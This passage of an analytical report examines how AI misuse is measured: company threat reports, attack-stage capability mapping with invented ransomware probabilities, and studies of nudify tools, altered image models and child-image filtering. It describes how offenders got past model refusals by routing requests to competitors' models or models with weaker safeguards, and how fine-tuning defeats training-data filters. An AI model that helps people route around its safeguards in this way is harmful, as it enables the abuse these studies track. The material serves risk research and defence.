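Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, as attackers did before, but AI did much of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums this up as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) similarly described offenders adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

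A familiar attack can still be new to the person who carries it out. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. They also built a search engine from tens of millions of stolen records for looking up people linked to a political movement. One of their methods exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress.

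Anthropic believes a campaign like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is plausible, but like GAO's estimate of the time saved by chatbots, it is not based on a comparison group. If Anthropic is right, the reduced need for skilled people is a concern, because it can increase both the number of people who attempt such campaigns and the number of victims each can reach.

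### Offenders who went elsewhere

A model's refusal doesn't always prevent harm. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan for a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. A red team would rightly count the refusal as a success, even though it seems to have prevented little.

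In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had it send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

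Blocking can still help if the models that remain available are less capable. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters restricted this work to its weakest models, which the company judges gave mainly clerical help. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A filter could therefore pass every test of its rules and still allow work that worries its developer.

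These biological cases may not be misuse. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists meant harm. It examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

None of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). This fits the tests before Fable 5's launch, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. But offenders had little time to try Fable 5, which was new in June and then unavailable for about three weeks. Some also switched to other models. The Chinese developer Zhipu, for example, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it considered their safeguards weaker. A model's low incident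 count may therefore partly reflect offenders moving to other models.

### Propaganda that few people saw

The amount of prohibited propaganda a model produces is a poor guide to its effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Anthropic found little sign that real readers engaged with the articles, and it put the operation in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks campaigns by how far they spread. A Russian operation reached the fourth category because a radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast the scripts it wrote with Claude.

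In a Russian-linked campaign reported by OpenAI, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to how popular the posting accounts were.

The first campaign OpenAI placed in the fifth category was also Russian and targeted Latin America. Yet its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the research published by the campaign's front organisation appears to be the work of local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. A red team that tested how readily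 ChatGPT writes propaganda would have learned little about this campaign.

### What the records leave out

Companies can only report the misuse they detect, and some kinds are easier to detect than others. In this invented example, most offenders disguise their requests:

| Invented figures | Open requests for malware | Requests disguised as ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts misusing the model | 1,000 | 5,000 |
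| Share the company detects | 50% | 2% |
| Accounts in its records | 500 | 100 |

Disguised requests account for five-sixths of the misuse but only one-sixth of the records. The company may then overrepresent them in its case studies by preferring to publish elaborate cases. Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts because Anthropic had enough detail about them, which probably favors accounts used for many things. We therefore can't tell from either the statistics or the case studies what share of all misuse would look like a red-team prompt.

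Changes in detection can also look like changes in behavior. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. If offenders' behavior had not changed, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others, to produce this rise. That would be a large improvement in six months, so at least some of the rise is probably real, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their percentages can't show this, because the share of risky accounts could rise while the total number of accounts fell.

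Each company also can't see what offenders do after they leave its platform. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. One developer of Chinese targeting software ran another model on a private network alongside Claude. Nobody keeps central records of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, so in a ranking by reported incidents, the models with the least oversight could look safest. Google's investigations of break-ins can partly fill this gap because they may find traces of any company's model, but only after someone has discovered the attack.

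The companies have a stake in what they report. Google announced its November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promotes the company's defensive product. Anthropic uses part of its September report to accuse Chinese competitors of copying its models. Both companies may well have their facts right, but outsiders can't see which cases they left out.

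None of the reports gives a usable denominator for calculating a rate of misuse. For the 832 accounts, we would need to know how many people tried to misuse Claude, or at least how many used it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, thinks we can now assume that all attackers use AI to some extent. If he is right, the number of attackers who use AI will soon be the same as the total number of attackers, and it will be more useful to ask how much AI helped them.

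### Comparing test scores with incidents

To test whether red-teaming predicts misuse, researchers would need each model version's red-team score, fixed before release, and its rate of confirmed misuse afterwards, for example per million conversations. They would need to count failed and successful attempts separately. If versions with worse scores consistently had higher rates of successful misuse, the scores would have some predictive value.

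The company would have to look for misuse equally hard in every version. It could check a random sample of conversations from each, but misuse may be too rare for that to be enough. If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, a sample of a million will contain about ten cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the measured one. It would take less work to have people check what an automated judge flags, as the Delft researchers did for Grok.

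The comparison would also need many versions. With three, the scores and the misuse rates would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and with four, one time in 24. Even a good match could mislead if a new version attracted different users or offenders moved to a competitor, so companies would ideally publish their figures together.

None of these threat reports makes this comparison. The closest published work is a study by Williams and colleagues, who compared test results for ChatGPT models with the forbidden content that later appeared in everyday traffic. But they didn't identify offenders or find out how the answers were used.

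For now, companies mainly use past misuse to design new tests. Alongside the September report, Anthropic's red team developed new evaluations of weapons engineering and of locating people from small pieces of information. Google has drawn on a catalogue of 12,000 cases for its evaluations. This should make tests more realistic, but a test built from past cases will resemble them, so a fair check of its predictions would have to use cases that came to light after the test was written.

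## Mapping what adversaries could do with a model

Researchers at Google DeepMind also used Google's catalogue of 12,000 cases to work out which parts of a cyberattack hold attackers back, so that they could test models on those parts. This method, called adversary capability mapping, starts with what an attacker has to do and identifies where a model would make it easier or cheaper.

Analysts first list the possible attackers and what each one wants. They break an attack into stages and estimate how much time and money each stage takes without AI and how often it succeeds. They identify the bottlenecks, where attackers lose the most time, money or attempts, and measure what the model changes there. Then they combine the stages to compare the whole attack with and without the model.

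In this invented example, a criminal steals a company's files and demands money not to publish them. The table shows the chance of success at each stage, first without AI and then with each of two models.

| Stage | No AI | Model that helps take over accounts | Model that helps copy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take over an administrator's account | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
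| Copy the files | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Get paid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole attack | 2% | 8% | 2.5% |

The model that copies files perfectly would get full marks in a test of file copying, but it raises the criminal's chance of success by only half a percentage point. The model that helps take over accounts quadruples that chance, even though it still fails more often than not. If a stage succeeds with probability *p*, improving it can multiply the chance of the whole attack succeeding by at most 1 ÷ *p*, which is 10 for taking over the account and 1.25 for copying the files.

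Costs matter in the same way. If an attempt costs $2,000 and succeeds 2% of the time, each success costs the criminal $100,000 on average. Raising the success rate to 8% cuts that to $25,000. A model that lowers the cost of an attempt to $500 without changing the success rate has the same effect, but the criminal then has to attack four times as many companies for each success as at the 8% rate.

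Multiplying the stages' success rates is correct only if each rate is the chance of success for attackers who have completed the earlier stages. Suppose two stages each work against half of all companies. If the halves overlap only by chance, an attacker can complete both stages against 25% of companies. If the same badly defended companies are vulnerable at both stages, the figure is 50%, and multiplying the two averages would underestimate the risk by half.

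### Describing the attacker

An analyst estimating what adversaries could do with a model needs to specify the attacker. A 10% chance of taking over an administrator's account might be about right for an amateur but far too low for a state's hackers. AI companies' policies often don't specify an attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in 12 developers' safety frameworks. One developer, Magic, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and four didn't describe an attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no descriptions, although they can't recall a model if they misjudge who will use it.

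Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would settle the description before testing, much as medical researchers register the plan for a trial. For hackers, analysts can borrow five tiers that the research institute RAND devised to judge who might steal a model's parameters. The lowest tier is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. The third is roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the top two cover the most capable state organisations.

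How a developer should score a test depends on which attacker it is worried about. A success rate over five attempts is appropriate for an attacker with little time or money, while a rate over 100 attempts is appropriate for a patient, well-funded one. A developer that hasn't decided between them has no good reason to report one figure rather than the other. Even a detailed profile of an attacker doesn't show how many such attackers exist, which matters just as much for the total harm.

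### From recorded attacks to 50 challenges

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's version of the method. The researchers combined Google's records of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks with Mandiant's records of break-ins, a public database of major incidents and security companies' reports. From these they chose seven typical attacks, favoring those that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to become easier with AI. The seven are phishing, malicious software, overloading a service with traffic, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks, and two that exploit flaws in websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

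The researchers divided each attack into seven stages, following a scheme from the defense company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares a weapon, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs software, controls that software remotely and finally achieves their goal, such as stealing files. To find the bottlenecks, they considered the time, labor and expertise each stage takes, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. In a zero-day attack, for example, finding a flaw that nobody else knows about can take specialists months. In phishing, the bottlenecks include learning enough about the victim and getting a malicious file or link to them.

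Rodriguez and colleagues compare their selection of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They want to track how the cost of the same attacks changes as models improve, and they plan to keep updating the selection because attackers, like shoppers, change their habits.

They then worked with outside organisations to write 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. A model could not have seen the answers in its training data, because the challenges were not based on public ones. In each, the model had to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, using no more than 30 commands. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash made 1,270 attempts, about 25 per challenge, and succeeded in 16% of them. It solved 12 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. (The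 paper's list of successes does include one hard challenge, solved in 10% of attempts, so one of these counts must be wrong.)

The scores varied widely between skills:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
| Developing malicious software | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that other tests focus on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that researchers underestimate how much AI could help attackers avoid detection. They may be right, but these scores are weak evidence for it. They report that challenges about avoiding detection usually needed shorter sequences of exact commands, which gave the model fewer chances to make mistakes. The 40% score may therefore partly reflect how the team wrote the challenges.

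The framework also calls for measuring how much a model reduces the resources each stage requires, but the researchers published success rates and inferred the savings from them. Success rates can misrepresent the savings, because a model might solve a challenge that never took attackers much effort, or save an expert many hours on one it can't solve alone. A trial comparing people with and without the model would measure the savings directly.

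### How quickly the scores went out of date

In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash could neither carry out a complete attack nor give significant help with a high-impact one. That was a reasonable conclusion about that model, but newer models and real attacks have made it out of date. Scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, give an idea of how fast models have improved. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the challenges in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least 55% later that year.

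Attackers were making progress too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations within a month in early 2025, demanding up to $500,000. The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed followed that November. In 2026, Google linked the zero-day exploit to AI, although exploiting vulnerabilities had been Gemini's weakest skill in DeepMind's test. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns.

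Gemini's mistakes suggest one reason why scores like these can rise so fast. The model often got a command slightly wrong, which was a particular problem in long sequences. If each command has a 95% chance of being right and any error ruins the attempt, a sequence of 30 commands succeeds about 21% of the time. At 99% per command, that rises to about 74%. A small gain in reliability can therefore remove most of a bottleneck, so analysts need to repeat the measurements for every new model. The list of attacks and stages should stay useful for longer, because attackers still have to get in, avoid detection and take what they want.

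### Estimating the harm in dollars

DeepMind's framework identifies the stages of an attack that an AI model makes easier but doesn't estimate the resulting harm. In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, tried to estimate that harm with nine risk models of cyberattacks. Each calculates an expected yearly loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

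The baseline in the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies involves a lot of guesswork. The attackers are groups of about ten criminals who get in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, copy the company's files, encrypt the originals and hope for a ransom of about $100,000. To estimate how many such groups exist, the researchers assumed that ransomware services had 700 criminal affiliates, of which 200 were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, 40% of those both copy and encrypt files, and 29% of those get in through such flaws. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

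The number of attempts was no easier to establish. A calculation from the groups' working time gave 150 attempts a year, one from past successes gave 350, and one from how often a group needs a success to stay motivated gave 400. The researchers chose 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Two of those calculations depend on a guess about how often attacks succeed, which the researchers estimated separately for each stage:

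| Stage of the ransomware attack, without AI | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in through the flaw | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Explore the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect valuable files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
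| Copy the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the company's systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Get paid | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives about a 6% chance of reaching encryption and a 2% chance of also getting paid. The chance of reaching encryption would be 0.1% if every low estimate were correct and 43% if every high estimate were. The realistic range is narrower, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but even moderate errors compound across ten stages.

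Getting paid is the tightest bottleneck in the table, and removing it would more than triple the attackers' chances. But in the paper's estimates, AI has almost no effect on this step, because payment depends on whether the victim has backups, insurance and money, not on how well the criminals write. A bottleneck is therefore a reason to worry about a model only if the model can help attackers get past it.

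### From benchmark scores to uplift

SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators of how much AI would help attackers. BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Cybersecurity experts looked at a task from one of the benchmarks, imagined attackers whose AI could solve it and every easier task, and estimated the effect on each part of the risk model. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After discussing one another's reasons, they estimated again.

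This took so much work that human experts made estimates only for the scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. SaferAI approached 43 people, and the nine who agreed to take part each had to make about 50 estimates. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of expert, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

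The researchers combined everything in a Bayesian network, which links quantities so that the probabilities for each depend on those that feed into it. The benchmark score feeds into the number of attackers, their attempts, the damage and the chance of success at each stage. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's estimates, calculates the yearly loss and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Using one expert at a time is sensible because someone who expects AI to help a lot at one stage may expect the same at others, and mixing experts within a single run would hide that pattern.

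The network partly accounts for the dependence between stages, since the experts estimated each stage assuming the attacker had completed the one before. But it treats every stage as either a success or a failure, so an attacker who gets in unnoticed has the same chances in later stages as one who leaves traces, when in reality the unnoticed attacker has better prospects. Attackers may also repeat a stage many times, for example when they spread from machine to machine, and the experts had to combine the repetitions into one number in their heads.

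### What the nine models estimate

For seven of the nine scenarios, SaferAI estimated that the AI available in late 2025 would increase the expected yearly loss if attackers had unrestricted access to it:

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected loss compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateur | Higher, with the largest rise of all |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three criminals | Higher |
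| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Overloading a service with traffic | Criminal group | Higher |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | Criminal group | Higher |
| Ransomware, large companies | Criminal group | Lower |
| Sabotage of a smaller electricity network | State-level hackers | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large electricity network | State-level hackers | Higher |
| Espionage against a defence company | Top state hackers | Lower |

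The two falls are probably not real. Claude's explanations say that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they calculated the average of an estimate as

**average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6**

Suppose the baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40. Its average is 13.5. If Claude raises the most likely value to 11 but gives a narrow range from 8 to 14, the average falls to 11, so the estimated risk goes down even though the best guess went up. Claude gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline in these scenarios, so the result reflects how it expressed its uncertainty at least as much as any view about espionage.

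The large rise for phishing is also somewhat suspect. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on, so Claude had to estimate how well AI would deceive people from how well it solved hacking puzzles. The conclusion is plausible because chatbots are good at writing personalized emails and collecting information about their recipients, but the benchmark scores provided little evidence for it.

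The estimates are very uncertain. In the one scenario where SaferAI could compare Claude's estimates with those of human experts, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences sometimes made the rise in total risk more than ten times as large in the human estimates as in Claude's. In the human estimates, a few very bad outcomes also accounted for much of the expected loss, which pulled the average above the middle half of the results. In almost every scenario, the range was wider for more capable AI.

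The human experts were not always careful. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and says they are not forecasts of real risk levels. That advice is right, and it also applies to rankings that depend on small differences.

No single factor explained most of the rise across the nine scenarios, so a developer that measured only the chance of success would miss much of it. For data theft with bought passwords, AI increased the number of attacks but not each attack's chance of success. There was no clear sign that AI would let ransomware groups move on to larger companies, and the evidence on sabotage was mixed.

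SaferAI and DeepMind also seem to disagree about where AI helps attackers most. SaferAI estimated that it helps most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, while DeepMind emphasised avoiding detection. They disagree partly because they divided attacks into stages differently. SaferAI's ransomware model has no separate stage for avoiding detection because the researchers counted it within the other stages. Two teams can therefore identify different bottlenecks in the same attack without either having made a mistake.

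### Where red-team results fit

In its nine models, SaferAI assumes that attackers can get past any safeguards, because people can still jailbreak even leading AI models. The researchers say a later version could include the probability that a jailbreak succeeds. Red-teaming could provide that probability.

In the invented example of the stolen files, an attacker succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 8% of the time with a model that helps take over accounts. If safeguards stop three-quarters of attackers from getting that help, and those attackers carry on without it, the average chance of success is

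**0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 2% = 3.5%**

The safeguards have removed three-quarters of the added risk, leaving 1.5 percentage points. If the model had only helped with copying files, the same safeguards and red-team result would have left about 0.1 percentage points. A red team can estimate the share of attackers who get through, but estimating how much risk they add requires mapping the attack.

The models also leave out defenders, who may respond to AI by improving their own systems. Jackson and colleagues include them in a sketch of a Bayesian network for phishing. Its variables include how believable the messages are, how well AI writes, who the attacker is, how many messages the filters catch and how quickly defenders adapt. If filters improve, the analyst enters the new catch rate and the network recalculates everything that depends on it. The sketch is meant to demonstrate the method, but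 it also illustrates that an unchanged AI model can become less dangerous as defenses improve.

### Routes that nobody put on the map

An analyst can estimate the chance of success only for routes that somebody has thought of. If a map contains one route with a 2% chance of success, and attackers find another with a 10% chance, an accurate estimate for the first may still be a poor guide to what happens. Basing the routes on recorded attacks, as DeepMind did, makes them realistic but favors methods that attackers already use. Zhang makes a similar criticism of the standard catalogues of attackers' techniques, which describe past behavior.

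SaferAI acknowledges that its method can't handle entirely new kinds of attack. It also struggles with familiar attacks that a particular group has never been able to attempt. Its example is unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of attackers is zero, so there is nothing to multiply, and an expert would have to guess how many people would try if AI made the attack feasible. This limitation matters because whether AI opens up an attack to new people is one of the main things a developer would want to know.

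Red-teaming can help map what adversaries could do with a model. For example, someone working from a list of past attacks might not have thought of the spoken scam that Microsoft's team built. Analysts could add such discoveries to the map and estimate how much they matter.

### Checking the estimates against events

Jackson and colleagues propose several checks for risk models like theirs. One is to enter only the information available before a known attack, such as the spying campaign of November 2025, and see whether the model would have predicted it. They leave this to future research and point out that data on attacks involving AI are often unavailable.

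This check would be informative but easy to pass by accident. Analysts who already know about an attack may build a model that predicts it, and a single attack is compatible with almost any estimate that isn't close to zero. Publishing estimates for many quantities in advance would be better, such as the number of ransomware attacks next year on companies of a given size. If the analysts gave 90% ranges for 20 unrelated quantities, about 18 of the true values should fall inside them.

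Another proposed check is whether a model's results agree with those of red-teaming. This is reasonable if the analysts haven't used red-team results to build the model. But Jackson and colleagues also recommend red-teaming as a source of data for the model, and if both uses drew on the same exercise, the agreement would mean very little.

Experts' estimates of uplift have been tested at least once, in the eight-week laboratory trial of novices in biology. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the share of participants who completed the core tasks, but the trial found no increase. One biology trial can't show that experts also overestimate AI's help with hacking, and it measured success in a laboratory rather than real misuse. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the higher human estimates in SaferAI's ransomware model are closer to the truth than Claude's.

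Analysts may never be able to check some of the most important numbers. Companies often don't disclose attacks and can't disclose those they never noticed, while criminals have little reason to report their failures. SaferAI found many figures on successful ransomware attacks but none on how often the kind of criminal group it studied tries and fails. Without that number, analysts could overestimate the attempts, underestimate the chance of success, and still correctly predict the number of successful attacks next year. They would then misjudge what a better AI model would change.

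## Mapping the tools behind non-consensual intimate images

In SaferAI's ransomware model, criminals had to complete ten stages, most of which took skill. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only a photograph and a tool that will alter it, and both are easy to get. If a tool already works nine times in ten, a perfect one could raise that person's chance of success by at most 11%. The total harm can still grow many times over, because it also depends on how many people come across such a tool and how many pictures each makes. A useful map of this misuse therefore has to include the businesses that connect people with these tools, as well as the models.

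### Eleven kinds of technology

In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) mapped the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images using more than a hundred sources, including academic studies, journalism, campaigners' reports, laws and companies' terms of service. They grouped the technologies by their role in the abuse and looked for more sources wherever they noticed a gap. To avoid speculating, they focused on technologies whose role several sources described.

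The map has 11 categories, grouped into five roles. Some examples below involve "nudify" services, which are apps and websites that turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude.

| Role | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; apps and websites that run them | The 2019 app DeepNude couldn't undress men because its training pictures showed only women |
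| Distribution | Social networks and other sites that carry the images | Eleven websites carried fake images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | Nearly all Google searches for a public figure's name plus "deepfake" led to a deepfake pornography site on the first page |
| Infrastructure | Platforms for developers; hosting, login and similar services | Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudify websites |
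| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors | In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment firms to cut off sellers |

Unlike SaferAI's risk models, the map contains no estimates of how much each category contributes. An analyst can use it to list the companies that could interrupt the abuse, but not to calculate how much the abuse would fall if, say, search engines hid nudify services. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet studied some important links between categories. They recommend measuring the "ripple effects" that a change in one category has on the others.

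### Between the model and the user

Ding and colleagues report that nudify services advertise their use of generative AI without naming the model, and they know of no study that has traced the services back to their models. A developer's model could therefore refuse every request in a red-team exercise while an altered copy ran inside a popular app, and people counting the app's victims could not link the app to the developer's model.

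These services reach many people. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show women naked or in minimal clothing. The apps had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. Downloads are a poor measure of abuse because some of these apps may have harmless uses and one user can make many pictures. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

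Companies that don't develop image models can also change how much abuse occurs. MrDeepFakes, a site with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider stopped working with it. The closure would not have changed the results of red-teaming image models. App stores have similar power. In April 2026, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes.

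Few American laws address these companies. Only five of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read explicitly target technology companies. Most of the others target the people who make, request or share the images. Federal law requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Minnesota went further in May 2026 with a law that bans websites and apps from letting users nudify pictures.

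### Almost 35,000 altered models

Open-weight models make these tools harder to map because users can alter the models and share the results. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted altered models on two hosting websites, Civitai and Hugging Face. On Civitai they found 34,439 with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders used almost exclusively for models that make realistic pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times since November 2022, and about 80% of the models were adaptors.

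The people these models depict are not all celebrities, and one was an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. Hawkins and colleagues also examined about 2,000 models of real people that users had built from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They found that 96% depicted women, and they found no sign that anyone depicted had consented.

Only 2,804 people had uploaded the "Celebrity" models, and one of them had uploaded 975. The models averaged more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. An obstacle that stopped 99% of people from altering a model might achieve little by itself, because the remaining 1% could upload altered models for everyone else to download. A threat model based only on what a typical offender can do alone would leave out this risk.

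Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of the month's Flux adaptors on Civitai depicted real people. The timing suggests that Flux contributed to the rise, though other changes that month may have too.

These figures measure the supply of tools better than they measure abuse. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they don't know how many of the models can make sexual images or how often people used them to do so. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude", perhaps because Civitai already banned sexual depictions of real people. The study also relied on uploaders to tag their models correctly, and it could not count models shared privately.

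In April 2025 Civitai banned all content based on real people's likenesses. According to Ding and colleagues, the news site 404 Media later found that users had copied over 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably reduced the public supply, though it could not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

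### What the Internet Watch Foundation counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). That was 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, or about 2.8 times as many per month. Girls appeared in 98% of the images with recorded age and gender (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). The IWF said some of the images showed children under two.

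The true increase could be smaller or larger. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says, when discussing its video figures, that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Its analysts also saw offenders move from still images to video as open-source video models became more widely available in 2025, a change that a count of images alone would miss. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, only 14% more than the year before. A near tripling of the monthly number of images would be a sharp break from that trend, so changes in where analysts looked may explain some of it.

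Children's own reports are consistent with this. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software. By the end of June, the service had acted on 268 reports of confirmed abuse material that involved suspected fakes, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

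The IWF wants companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before releasing them. Its totals don't identify the model behind each image, so they can't show whether such evaluations work. If most of the images came from altered open-weight models, as Kale and colleagues believe, better refusals in the leading chatbots would hardly change the totals.

### Filtering children out of the training data

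Developers could instead try to keep a model from learning what it needs to produce abuse images. Child-safety groups recommend removing pictures of children from any training data that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives. They could not lawfully try to generate CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a proxy, with the glasses standing in for the sexual content.

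They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. In one collection, the best method caught 94% of the pictures with children but also wrongly flagged 35% of those without. In a training set of billions of pictures, that method would miss millions of children.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch on two collections, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million pictures. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering. Paid raters judged whether the models' pictures showed a child in glasses. The researchers measured difficulty by the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of getting at least one such picture.

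For filtered models that nobody had altered, that number was at most 12, which means at least 22% of prompts succeeded. Filtering made the task harder, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older, but a determined person could try 12 prompts in very little time.

If a closed model's developer bans users after three such prompts, a user's chance of success falls from 95% to about 53%. Filtering might therefore be more useful combined with other safeguards than alone, but Creţu and colleagues did not test combinations.

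Filtering gave almost no protection once the researchers had altered the models. With the smaller collection, they then needed one more prompt for the filtered model than for the unfiltered one, and with the larger collection they needed no more. When they altered models to depict a particular child, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models.

Better detection would not solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tried to make a version of Stable Diffusion draw a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. They made at least 100 attempts using prompts alone, and all of them failed. After they altered the model, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

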